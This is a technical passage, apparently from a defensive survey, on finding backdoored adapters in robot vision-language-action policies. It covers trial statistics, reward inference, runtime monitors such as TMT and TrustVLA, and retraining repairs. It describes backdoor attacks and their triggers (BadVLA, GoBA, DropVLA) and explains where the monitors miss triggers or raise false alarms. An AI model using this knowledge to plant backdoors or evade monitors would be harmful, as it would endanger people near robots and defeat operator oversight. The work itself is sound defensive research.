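Ten trusted adapters of rank 32 span at most 320 directions, or 7.8% of the space in a layer with 4,096 input dimensions. If the trigger direction is random, restricting a new adapter to those directions reduces the push of length 5 from the rank-one example to about 0.39. Training could compensate by making the adapter stronger, but the adapter would then also react more to ordinary scenes that use the same directions.

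Real triggers are seldom random directions. If the trigger is a mug and the trusted adapters handle mugs, the trigger's direction is probably already in their span. An unconditional preference for a harder grip may also be in the span, because the trusted grasping adapters control grip too. A legitimate new skill, however, may need directions outside the span. Ding's colluding adapters are another reason not to treat everything inside the span as safe.

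*SC-LoRA* (2025) tested a related restriction on a language model fine-tuned on mathematics data that included a small share of harmful examples. The model lost almost none of its safety, and its mathematics score was 3.79 points higher than with full fine-tuning. Ordinary LoRA could also preserve safety when training changed the weights more cautiously, but the model then learned less mathematics. The experiment measured general loss of safety, so it does not show whether such a restriction would stop a backdoor with a specific trigger.

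An operator who did not control the training could apply the same idea to a finished adapter by measuring what share of its weight change lies outside the trusted span. A large share would justify closer inspection, although a benign adapter for an unfamiliar task could also produce one. An adapter with a small share could still be poisoned, because a backdoor or a changed preference can use the same directions as the trusted adapters.

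## Comparing a robot's behaviour before and after a swap

An adapter can pass every file check and still change the robot's behaviour, so a team may want to run the robot before and after the swap and compare. The success rate, where most teams would start, is a weak test even of ordinary performance.

### How many trials a success rate needs

Suppose the trusted adapter succeeds in 95% of trials and the new one in 93%. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for these rates and $n$ for the number of trials of each adapter. The difference a team observes varies from test to test with a standard error of

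$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

At the 5% significance level, a test reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To get that result 80% of the time (80% power), the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.95\times0.05+0.93\times0.07)}{(0.95-0.93)^2}\approx2{,}200$$

Finding no significant difference between the old and new adapters in a small test does not establish that they are equally good. If both succeed 95% of the time, a test needs about 1,900 trials of each to have an 80% chance of showing, with 97.5% confidence, that the new one is less than two percentage points worse. At two minutes a trial, running both adapters would take about 127 hours.

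Rare triggers need a different calculation. If a trigger appears in 1 of 1,000 ordinary episodes, the chance that $n$ episodes all miss it is $0.999^n$. Seeing it at least once with 95% probability requires

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx3{,}000$$

That one episode would barely change the success count, because a policy with 95% success fails in about 150 of 3,000 episodes anyway. At the same confidence, fifty episodes without a trigger rule out only triggers that appear in more than about 6% of episodes. If the trigger is an object that never enters the test room, no number of ordinary episodes will reveal it. Testers can place likely objects in the scene, much as Lelle used probe phrases on language-model adapters, but they have to guess the right one. For language models, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tests methods that look for the planted behaviour in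 the differences between the fine-tuned model and its public base.

### Measuring more than success

A much smaller test can find an unconditional change if it measures the behaviour that changed. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds eight kinds of measurement to LIBERO and RoboCasa without altering the tasks. The measurements cover contact forces, movement of objects not involved in the task, tilting or slipping of the held object, joint torque, and contact between parts of the arm. A run counts as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons or the robot pushes an uninvolved object more than 5 millimetres.

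Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of their LIBERO runs, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. Success rate was also a poor guide to which policy was safer. GR00T-N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's, but more of its runs were unsafe (28.0% against 22.6%).

These figures show that ordinary policies already break the limits often, which makes tampering harder to detect. By the formula above, detecting a rise in unsafe runs from 2% to 20% takes about 44 trials of each adapter, but detecting a rise of the same size from 20% to 38% takes about 96.

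In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham (2026) added a collision guard to navigation agents in a simulator that lets them slide along obstacles. The success rate did not change, but the share of collision-free successes rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points. A tampered adapter could do the opposite, causing more collisions without changing the success rate.

Counting violations alone can also mislead, because a robot that fails early has little chance to damage anything. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) therefore sorts runs into safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. In the LIBERO comparison, OpenVLA had the smallest share of unsafe successes (10.8%), but it also had many unsafe failures.

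Detecting a change in behaviour usually takes fewer trials when testers record a distance or a force than when they count violations of a limit. Suppose a robot passes a person at an average distance of 40 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 10, and a new adapter reduces the average to 35. If the distances follow a bell curve, about 63 trials of each adapter are enough to detect the shift. Counting only the runs that come closer than 25 centimetres takes about 180, because a pass at 26 centimetres is counted the same as one at 60. If differences between scenes account for half the variance in distance, testing both adapters in the same scenes reduces the 63 trials to about 32.

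A team still has to choose what to measure. The scenes in *SafeVLA-Bench* contain no people, so its scores would not detect this shift.

### The base model and two adapters on the same scenes

An operator can run the base model alone, then with the trusted adapter, then with the new one, all on the same scenes. The trusted adapter should preferably be for the same task as the new one. The comparison includes the base model alone because it may itself be poisoned, and comparing only the two adapters would leave it out. No published study appears to have tried this comparison on a poisoned robot adapter, so the case for it is based on general statistical reasoning.

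| Violations, base alone | With the trusted adapter | With the new adapter | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | Many | The new adapter, or the data or reward behind it |
| Many | Many | Many | The base model if the same happens on other tasks, otherwise this task |
| Few | Many | Many | Data or a reward that both adapters share, or the task itself |
| Many | Few | Many | The base model, with a habit that only the trusted adapter corrects |

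Running the base model alone helps distinguish a poisoned base from a poisoned dataset that several adapters share. The task itself is at fault when the scene or the instructions make the violation hard to avoid, for example when the arm cannot reach a cup without touching the glass in front of it. A person can check for this by steering the arm through the same scene. Some tasks also require movements that would be faults elsewhere. Fan and colleagues drop the tilt limit when the robot must put a bottle in a wine rack, because otherwise every successful policy would appear unsafe.

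The first column is the weak point, because the base model may be unable to do the task without an adapter. If the robot never grasps the cup, for example, the test cannot show whether it would grip too hard. The operator can then compare only the parts of the task that all three policies reach, such as the approach to the cup. If the violation depends on a trigger, the trigger must also be in the scene. Otherwise all three columns show few violations, even if the base model has a backdoor.

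For such tests, *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends writing down the criteria for success in advance, matching the starting positions, and alternating between policies in one session without telling the evaluator which one is running. In the team's own laboratory, a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but after someone rearranged the laboratory, it failed all eight runs from the same starting positions. If the team had swapped adapters at that moment, they might have blamed the new adapter. Running the trusted adapter again in the same session would have corrected the mistake. Running it once more after unloading the new adapter can also show whether a change remains, for instance because the software merged the new adapter into the base.

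### Deciding whether a difference is real

Suppose that in 50 scenes the trusted adapter causes one violation and the new one causes ten. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would divide the 11 violations so unevenly. If the adapters behaved alike, the probability that the trusted adapter would have at most one of them is

$$\frac{\binom{50}{1}\binom{50}{10}+\binom{50}{0}\binom{50}{11}}{\binom{100}{11}}\approx0.0039$$

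An equally uneven split in the other direction has the same probability, so the two-sided value is $p\approx0.008$.

Fisher's test doesn't account for both adapters having run on the same scenes. McNemar's exact test compares them scene by scene, using only the scenes in which their results differed. If the trusted adapter's one violation was in one of the ten scenes where the new adapter had a violation, the new adapter did worse in all nine scenes where the results differed, and $p\approx0.004$. If it was in another scene, the new adapter did worse in ten scenes and better in one, and $p\approx0.012$.

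Testing many measures makes false alarms more likely. With the eight kinds of measurement in *SafeVLA-Bench*, a simple correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by eight, to 0.00625, so the p-value of 0.008 from Fisher's test is no longer significant. A team should therefore choose one or two main measures before testing.

A very small $p$ shows that the new adapter causes more violations than this particular trusted one, but it does not prove tampering, because two untampered adapters from different training runs can also differ. A team would need to test several untampered adapters to know how much variation is normal. If their violation rates ranged from 2% to 20%, the new adapter's rate would be within the normal range.

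### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Robot trials are slow, so a team will want to look at the results as they arrive. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every trial makes a false positive more likely. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) found that repeating Barnard's test, a relative of Fisher's exact test, after each trial produced more false positives than the test's stated limit. Their method, STEP, sets a stopping rule in advance for up to a chosen maximum number of trials, so the team can check the results after each one.

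On a towel-folding task with observed success rates of 56% and 92%, STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each policy, compared with the 50 the team had run. It could not distinguish Octo, another VLA, from OpenVLA on a task where they succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials. The authors estimate that distinguishing them would take about 500 trials, and the formula for a fixed number of trials gives 490. Stopping early saves many trials when the difference is large, but small differences still take many trials to detect.

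STEP handles only success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to any score between 0 and 1 with a method called N-SCORE. Let $r_{0,n}$ and $r_{1,n}$ be the severity of the worst violation in trial $n$ with the trusted adapter and the new one. The test starts with $X_0=1$ and updates

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\,\big[1+\xi_n\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big]$$

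where $\xi_n$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. It stops when $X_n$ reaches 20. If the new adapter is no worse on average, $X_n$ has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team looks.

With $\xi_n=0.5$ and a constant difference of 0.2, $X_n$ grows by 10% per trial and reaches 20 after 32 trials. With a difference of 0.05, it reaches 20 after 122 trials. Real differences vary from trial to trial, which slows this growth. On existing robot data, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that scored only success.

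Comparing three policies in pairs takes three comparisons, and a 5% error rate for each could add up to a 15% chance of at least one mistake. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) limits the chance of any error in the whole ranking. Once a comparison is settled, its share of the permitted error goes to the others. The method also gives more trials to policies that are hard to tell apart. It needed up to half as many robot trials as other rigorous methods. However, it draws a new scene for every run, so a team using it unchanged would lose the benefit of matched scenes.

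The guarantees of all three methods apply only to the kinds of scene used in the test. If the backdoor's trigger never appears in those scenes, the methods can correctly find no difference between a clean adapter and a backdoored one.

### Inferring a cost from behaviour

Instead of testing for particular violations, a team could try to work out what the robot is pursuing. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. One version reverses the formula from the drawer experiment, in which training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If a robot can take route A or route B, the difference in their scores is

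$$r(A)-r(B)=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}-\ln\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ gives the frequencies with the adapter and $\pi_0$ those of the base model alone. Suppose the base model takes each route half the time. If a new adapter raises the share of runs on the route close to people to 88%, that route's inferred score is about $2\beta$ higher than the other's. If the trusted adapter lowers the share to 12%, it is about $2\beta$ lower. The sign of the preference has changed, even if every run succeeds.

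The size of the preference remains unknown because $\beta$ cannot be determined from the behaviour. A strong preference that training followed loosely produces the same behaviour as a weak one followed closely. The formula applies only if training balanced reward against staying close to the base model. For an adapter trained by imitation, the result describes the habits of the demonstrators, who may have had no single reward in mind.

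Many rewards fit the same behaviour. In linear-quadratic control, Huang and Zhu prove that each cost has a unique best policy, but that a policy can be best for more than one cost. For example, a robot that minimises $2x^2+2u^2$ moves exactly like one that minimises $x^2+u^2$.

Ng, Harada and Russell identified a less obvious case in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and add

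$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from state $s$ to $s'$. Over a run of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the additions sum to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. In a long discounted run the first part fades away. The rest depends only on where the robot started, so it cannot affect which policy is best.

Shaping can therefore make an honest change look suspicious. In the one-dimensional cost example, adding $-0.2x$ moved the robot's resting point to 0.1. Adding $-0.2u$ would not move it, although the two terms look almost the same in code. The movements $u$ add up to the robot's total displacement, so the added term contributes the same amount for every controller that brings the robot from its starting point to 0. A controller that stopped the robot anywhere else would incur the cost $x^2$ at every step, indefinitely.

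In a known environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by shaping, a positive scale factor, changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same, or a combination of these (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023, *STARC*). An inspector who finds any other difference knows that the rewards rank some pair of policies differently, though the best policy may still be the same.

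### Changing the scene to reveal a preference

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that can reach three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so nothing looks wrong until A becomes unavailable. For a robot, A could be a clear route, B a slow detour and C a route close to people. If a box blocked the clear route, the robot's choice would show which of the other two the adapter favours.

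Theory supports testing in several environments. Behaviour in a single environment leaves the reward ambiguous, but Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a tester who can choose new environments needs only a few to recover the reward as fully as possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that behaviour in two suitable environments, or under two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant if the agent follows a particular model of noisy choice. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for checking in advance whether a set of environments is enough.

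These results assume that the agent finds a good policy for each environment. A VLA has fixed weights, and when a box blocks its usual route, it may freeze or repeat a movement from its training data. This would reflect a lack of skill rather than a preference. Small changes to familiar scenes are therefore more informative than entirely new scenes, and the trusted adapter should be tested on the same changes.

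### The EPIC distance between rewards

If a team has both the trusted reward and the new one, it can compare them directly without training a policy. Gleave and colleagues developed a measure for this, the EPIC distance (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It first removes any shaping from each reward $R$:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

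Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the tester chooses. The distance then depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two results over a sample of transitions:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, and exactly opposite ones have a distance of 1. If a reward depends only on the state the robot arrives in, the first step merely subtracts a constant. As *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, $\rho$ is then just the correlation between the original rewards. The three routes provide a small example, with each route equally common in the sample:

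| Reward | Clear route | Detour | Route close to people | $\rho$ with honest reward | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest, times ten | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Last two preferences swapped | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opposite | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

A robot that follows the original reward and one that follows the swapped reward both take the clear route whenever they can, even though the distance between the two rewards is 0.5.

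EPIC needs access to both rewards, so it cannot help an operator who receives only an adapter file. The operator could compare rewards inferred from behaviour, but these have all the ambiguities described above. EPIC also compares rewards for single transitions, whereas a reward model such as RoboReward scores a whole video. Gleave and colleagues tested a simpler distance that compares total scores over complete runs, but it gave 0.56 rather than 0 for two equivalent rewards because the starting positions varied.

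A small EPIC distance also gives only a limited guarantee. Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance bounds how much reward the robot loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. Skalse and colleagues object that training seldom finds the best policy, and that EPIC gives no such bound for policies in general. Their own distances give that bound, but computing them requires knowing how actions change the state, which is easier in a simulator than on a physical robot.

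EPIC also fails to detect the swap when the trigger is missing from the samples. In the three-route example, suppose nobody samples the route close to people. The honest and swapped rewards both score the clear route above the detour, so their correlation is 1 and their distance falls from 0.5 to 0.

Gleave and colleagues built a larger version of this failure, a reward called Mirage for a simulated maze. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it assigns a higher reward than at the real goal. With transitions from random movement, its distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the distances of two learned rewards that trained good policies. With transitions from an expert, who almost never went near the spot, Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward. The distance rose to 0.397 only with a mixture of expert and random movement.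 A reward that is false only when a trigger is present would also go undetected unless the sample included the trigger.

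## Monitoring the running robot on unfamiliar tasks

Tests before deployment cover only the scenes that testers think of. A monitor that reads the policy's internal state during every run could react to a trigger whenever it appears, even months later. But by then the robot may be doing tasks that nobody tested, and a monitor trained on normal runs may flag all the new objects, instructions and movements as suspicious.

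### Unfamiliar scenes and false alarms

Most monitors for VLAs predict failure rather than look for backdoors. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses two signals. One measures how far the features in the policy's last layer are from those of its fine-tuning data. The other compares successive plans, which overlap because many VLAs plan more actions than they carry out before planning again. If the overlapping parts are repeatedly inconsistent, the policy is probably failing. With π0.5, the overlap signal worked better on a precise task with blocks, and the feature signal worked better on a long task with a drawer.

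A backdoor may trigger neither the plan-consistency signal nor the feature signal. A robot that smoothly carries out an attacker's task would presumably produce consistent plans. The feature signal responds to anything unfamiliar, although Seligmann and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar scene need not end in failure.

Failures may look similar across tasks. *SAFE* (2025) reports that when the VLA π0-FAST was failing on LIBERO-10, its internal features fell in the same region regardless of the task. Monitoring for that region could help against BadVLA, but it is less likely to help against GoBA, because a robot diverted to another goal still reaches and grasps competently.

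A monitor that is good at distinguishing the steps just before a failure from other steps can still raise too many alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of one OpenVLA layer, using runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. In failed runs, it separated the steps just before the failure from the other steps with an AUC of 0.972. Yet it gave 3.32 warnings per run when nothing covered the image, even though Mahato and Ren had used those same runs to set the warning threshold. OpenVLA fails about 43% of these tasks with a clear view, so some warnings may have been justified. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUC fell to 0.689.

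Part of the problem is that a monitor checks the robot many times in each run. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a run has 60 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.999^{60}\approx5.8\%$$

if the errors are independent. Mahato and Ren set their threshold at the 95th percentile of individual steps, so about 5% of ordinary steps exceed it by design. A threshold based on the highest score in each complete run avoids this.

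### Two scores from inside the policy

*TMT* (2026) introduces a detector that looks for backdoors on tasks it was not fitted on. The user needs access to the policy's internal state and a set of trusted runs without a trigger, but does not need examples of the trigger or a clean copy of the policy. The trusted runs come from the suspect policy itself and count as normal whether or not the robot completes its task.

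Each time the policy plans its next actions, it turns the images and the instruction into a table $X$ of $N$ tokens, with $d$ numbers each, and passes it through its layers. TMT computes one score from $X$ and another from what happens between two adjacent layers.

For the input score, TMT trains a network $f$ on mixtures of ordinary tokens and random noise $\epsilon$,

$$Z=(1-t)X+t\epsilon$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict $\epsilon-X$ from the mixture, and it also receives the average of the tokens from the previous planning step. At $t=0$ the mixture is just $X$. The noise averages zero and nothing in the input reveals it, so the best prediction is $-X$. The score measures how far the network falls short of that:

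$$s_{\text{in}}=\frac{\|X+f(X)\|^2}{Nd}$$

If one entry of $X$ is 2, a network output of −1.9 for that entry adds 0.01 to the sum, and an output of −1.2 adds 0.64. The method depends on the network having learned the patterns of ordinary scenes, because the formula alone does not guarantee larger errors on unfamiliar tokens. A network that had learned to reverse the sign of any number would give every scene a score of zero.

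The layer score uses a second network. Let $H_\ell$ be the table of tokens at layer $\ell$. The step to the next layer, divided by its usual size $\sigma_\ell$, is

$$\Delta_\ell=\frac{H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

and the second network predicts $\Delta_\ell$ from $H_\ell$. The score is the average error over the tokens with the largest errors, which makes sense if a trigger affects only a few of them. The policy's weights determine the step completely, so the second network is in effect a small imitation of the policy's layers. A perfect imitation would predict triggered runs as well as ordinary ones. A trigger can raise the score only because the imitation has never practised on whatever the layer does when the trigger is present.

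TMT then sets the thresholds on further trigger-free runs that it has not used for training. For the input score, it takes the highest score $m$ in each run and sets

$$\tau=Q_{0.99}(m)+\text{MAD}(m)$$

where $Q_{0.99}$ is the 99th percentile and MAD is the median distance of the maxima from their own median. For the layer score, it asks how rarely a trigger-free run reaches the observed value. An alarm sounds if either score crosses its threshold.

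The detector monitors only one pair of adjacent layers, which it can choose only after an earlier incident. The robot works on familiar tasks until the input score flags a run. If the layer errors in that run are also unusual, TMT treats the run as a confirmed backdoor incident and selects the pair with the most abnormal error. Nobody has to label the run as malicious, but because the confirmation comes from the detector's own scores, a strange but harmless run could cause it to monitor the wrong layers.

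### Results on tasks new to the detector

The main test used OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-10. TMT's developers fitted the detector on three tasks and tested it on the other seven. For comparison, they also fitted it on all ten tasks, and they tested each score on its own. The table gives the share of triggered runs that raised an alarm and, for the complete detector, the share of trigger-free runs that did.

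| Attack | Tasks used for fitting | Input score alone | Layer score alone | Both scores | False alarms, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| BadVLA | Three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | All | 95.4% | 88.8% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | Three | 0.57% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA | All | 100% | 72.0% | 100% | 1.25% |
| DropVLA | Three | 15.2% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 0% |

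On new tasks, the input score detected few triggered runs for GoBA and DropVLA, while the layer score detected about as many as before. Used alone, the input score rarely mistook a new task for an attack, giving false alarms in at most 1.14% of runs. Perhaps a threshold loose enough to accept three different tasks also lets triggered runs pass.

The threshold seems to cause many of the misses. For DropVLA on new tasks, *TMT* reports an AUC of 1.000, so nearly every triggered run scored higher than every trigger-free one. A lower threshold would have caught almost all the triggered runs without false alarms, but an operator could not have known where to set it. STRIP, an older method that disturbs the input and checks how the prediction responds, shows the same problem with GoBA. Fitting it on three tasks instead of all of them lowered its AUC only from 0.95 to 0.94, but reduced the share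 of triggered runs it detected from 80.4% to 4%.

The percentages match 350 runs per condition for BadVLA and GoBA but 250 for DropVLA, so the DropVLA test may have covered only five of the seven tasks. Even with no false alarms in 250 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be about 1%. The tasks were new to the detector but evidently not to the policies, which completed 94% to 95% of ordinary LIBERO-10 runs. *TMT* describes the whole comparison as post-hoc, so its developers may have chosen some settings after seeing results.

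False alarms at the GoBA rate would be a serious nuisance. A robot that does 200 jobs a day would stop without cause about 17 times, compared with about once at the BadVLA rate. As with file screening, nearly all alarms would be false if triggers were rare.

An alarm can also come too late. TMT detected BadVLA in the same planning step that the trigger appeared, GoBA an average of 0.28 steps after the trigger, and DropVLA an average of 5.7 steps after it. DropVLA is meant to open the gripper almost at once, so in many runs the object would probably have fallen before the alarm.

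Some of the detector's alarms may also be reactions to novelty rather than to the backdoor. Every triggered run contained something that the trigger-free runs did not, such as a patch or an unfamiliar box, and *TMT* includes no runs with an unfamiliar but harmless object.

In tests on two other models, again with GoBA and new tasks, TMT detected 87.7% of triggered runs on π0.5 with no false alarms and 83.3% on VLA-Adapter with 0.67% false alarms. VLA-Adapter is a complete small VLA despite its name, and the test did not involve swapping adapters.

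In a small physical test, a robot arm running π0.5 did four pick-and-place tasks, two for fitting and two for testing, with 30 runs per test task. The trigger, an eggplant, made the robot pick up a knife. TMT detected every triggered run without a false alarm. The reported percentages suggest 60 runs with the trigger and 60 without, in which case the true miss rate and false-alarm rate could each still be as high as about 5%. A simple novelty detector that uses only the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, also scored perfectly. That detector had missed every triggered run in simulation with π0.5, so the physical test was probably easy.

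### Uniform uncertainty as a warning sign

TrustVLA, the defence by Fu and colleagues, looks for a particular pattern inside the policy. For each image token in each layer, it passes the internal state through the language model's output layer, which gives a score for every word in a vocabulary of size $V$. The exponentials of these scores add up to the total evidence $E$, and the token's uncertainty is

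$$u=\frac{V}{E+2V}$$

In an ordinary scene, uncertainty varies across the image. Suppose two tokens have evidence of $V$ and $4V$, and so uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.17. If a trigger multiplies the evidence everywhere by ten, the uncertainties drop to 0.083 and 0.024, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.17 to 0.06. Fu and colleagues observed this flattening in policies with BadVLA and INFUSE backdoors. Their score adds up signs of low uncertainty, high evidence and an unusual spread in the first layer, and they raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold set from trigger-free runs.

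After an alarm, TrustVLA tries to remove the cause. It looks for parts of the image that receive more attention in late layers than in the model as a whole, and covers candidate regions of up to 16 tokens, about 6% of the image. A region counts as the likely trigger only if covering it brings the score back below the threshold. TrustVLA then fills the region in from its surroundings and gives the repaired image to the policy. If no region passes the test, the system enters a fail-safe state.

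In their own tests of TrustVLA on OpenVLA, Fu and colleagues used 2,000 triggered and 2,000 trigger-free runs for each attack. TrustVLA detected 99.5% of triggered BadVLA runs and all triggered INFUSE runs, with no false alarms. It also raised the success rate in triggered runs from zero to between 84.0% and 97.6% on the four LIBERO suites.

On a physical arm, the BadVLA trigger cut success to one run in 30 on each of two tasks, putting strawberries in a bowl and arranging blocks. TrustVLA raised this to 15 in 30 for the strawberries and 24 in 30 for the blocks. Without the trigger, the poisoned policy succeeded in 17 and 28 runs. An untampered policy had succeeded in 26 of the strawberry runs, so poisoning noticeably reduced performance on that task even without the trigger.

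The absence of false alarms depends on calibrating with enough trigger-free runs from the robot's own surroundings. In a separate check on recorded features, the false-alarm rate was 17% with five calibration samples and 2.5% with 40. Fu and colleagues also put two harmless patches in the image, with 20 runs for each, and neither caused an alarm. The test is small, but it addresses whether novelty alone causes an alarm, which TMT's experiments leave open.

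When TMT's developers tested TrustVLA against other attacks, it did much worse. The table below shows their results for TrustVLA and for ReDiffuser, a confidence check they adapted from a robot-planning method. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Tasks used for fitting | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustVLA | All | 100% / 0.2% | 18.6% / 22.2% | 10.0% / 21.9% |
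| TrustVLA | Three | 100% / 0.57% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser | All | 100% / 3.6% | 69.0% / 4.4% | 93.8% / 9.4% |
| ReDiffuser | Three | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% |

ReDiffuser worked fairly well on familiar tasks and much less well on new ones. TrustVLA missed most GoBA and DropVLA runs even on familiar tasks, so new tasks cannot be the main reason for those misses. It may have missed them because Fu and colleagues derived TrustVLA's score from BadVLA and INFUSE, which both wreck the robot's behaviour, whereas GoBA and DropVLA leave most of it coherent. The DropVLA trigger in this test also included the word "carefully", but TrustVLA looks only for visual triggers.

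These figures come from a competing team that had to adapt TrustVLA to its own set-up, partly because OpenVLA-OFT does not choose its actions through the word scores that TrustVLA relies on. An independent comparison would be more convincing, though the adapted version reproduced the good result on BadVLA.

### What changes when an operator swaps the adapter

*TMT* tested new tasks with unchanged weights. An adapter swap changes the weights, usually along with the task. If the operator replaces adapter 1 with adapter $k$, a layer's output for the same input $x$ differs by

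$$(C_k-C_1)\,x$$

After an adapter swap, the network behind TMT's layer score still predicts the old adapter's output. Even if both adapters are clean, its error now includes the difference between the old and new outputs, and if that difference is large, the alarm will sound all the time. If the error jumps right after a swap, the operator can conclude only that the weights have changed. The layer score accounted for nearly all of TMT's success on new tasks, but it may be the part of TMT that copes worst with a new adapter.

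An operator would therefore probably have to refit the monitor for each adapter. The feature signal in *VLA-FAIL* supports this, because Seligmann and colleagues compute its reference statistics after each round of fine-tuning, from that round's data. A useful estimate of a 99th percentile needs at least 100 runs, which at two minutes each would take over three hours per adapter, although trial runs from before installation could be used. A system like RoboBRIDGE would also have to switch monitors whenever it swapped adapters. TMT's input score uses tokens from the previous planning step, which may come from the old adapter, so it would make sense to clear the stored tokens at each swap, as TMT does at the start of a run.

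If the adapter does not change the vision encoder or the other input layers, the policy's main layers receive the same tokens before and after the swap. The input score then remains valid, but it cannot distinguish a poisoned adapter from a clean one. It can only respond to an odd-looking object, whether or not that object affects the adapter's behavior.

Refitting does not remove the need for an earlier incident. If the new adapter contains a different backdoor, the layers that TMT chose for the old one may no longer be the right ones to watch. Until the new backdoor has been observed on a familiar task, the operator presumably has only the input score. For GoBA on new tasks, that score alone flagged 0.57% of triggered runs and 1.14% of trigger-free runs.

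An unconditional change is even harder to detect, because the monitor learns what is normal from the suspect policy. If a new adapter always steers the arm five centimetres closer to people, every run used for fitting contains that behaviour, and the monitor treats it as normal. The same happens with a backdoor if its trigger is present during fitting, for example if INFUSE's blue mug stands on the kitchen counter in all the supposedly trigger-free runs. An operator could instead monitor the new adapter with a monitor fitted to the trusted one, but it would also flag harmless differences.

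### Repairing the policy or the image

Once an operator knows the trigger, retraining can remove its effect. *TMT* describes a method called self-distillation, which uses the backdoored policy $\pi$ as its own teacher. The method requires pairs of scenes that are identical except for the trigger. The teacher sees only the trigger-free image $o$ and chooses an action, and the simulator carries out that action in both scenes. A copy of the policy, the student $\pi_\psi$, learns to choose the same action whether it sees $o$ or the triggered image $\tilde o$:

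$$\min_\psi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\|\pi_\psi(o)-\pi(o)\|^2+\|\pi_\psi(\tilde o)-\pi(o)\|^2\right]$$

The student starts as an exact copy, so at first the left-hand term is zero and only the triggered images change the weights. As the student changes, the left-hand term preserves the student's ordinary behaviour.

On LIBERO-10, success with the trigger present rose from almost zero to 92.2% for BadVLA, 94.8% for GoBA and 95.5% for DropVLA. Success without the trigger fell by 2.2 points for BadVLA and changed by 0.4 points for the other two. *TMT* calls these results preliminary. They cover only the triggers used in the retraining, so a second backdoor with a different trigger could survive.

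The need for paired scenes is the main practical obstacle. TMT's alarm shows when something is wrong but not which object caused it. TrustVLA's search could sometimes locate the object, since it marks a region that someone could cut out and paste into other recordings. The teacher-student method also treats the teacher's trigger-free actions as correct, so the student copies any change that does not depend on the trigger.

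If the backdoor is in the base model and the student's corrections are in one task's adapter, the backdoor returns as soon as the operator loads another adapter. To prevent this, the operator would have to make the repair in the base model or repeat it for every adapter.

A defence can instead repair the image, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged and does not require knowledge of the trigger. TrustVLA does this by filling in a suspicious region. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had earlier proposed a related method, Bera. It computes the average and spread of the policy's visual tokens over a sample of successful runs and flags any token that lies too far outside this distribution. Some flagged tokens belong to harmless objects, so Bera keeps only those that also attract strong attention in the later layers. It then covers the matching parts of the image and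 uses a separate network, trained on images from the same tasks, to redraw them from their surroundings.

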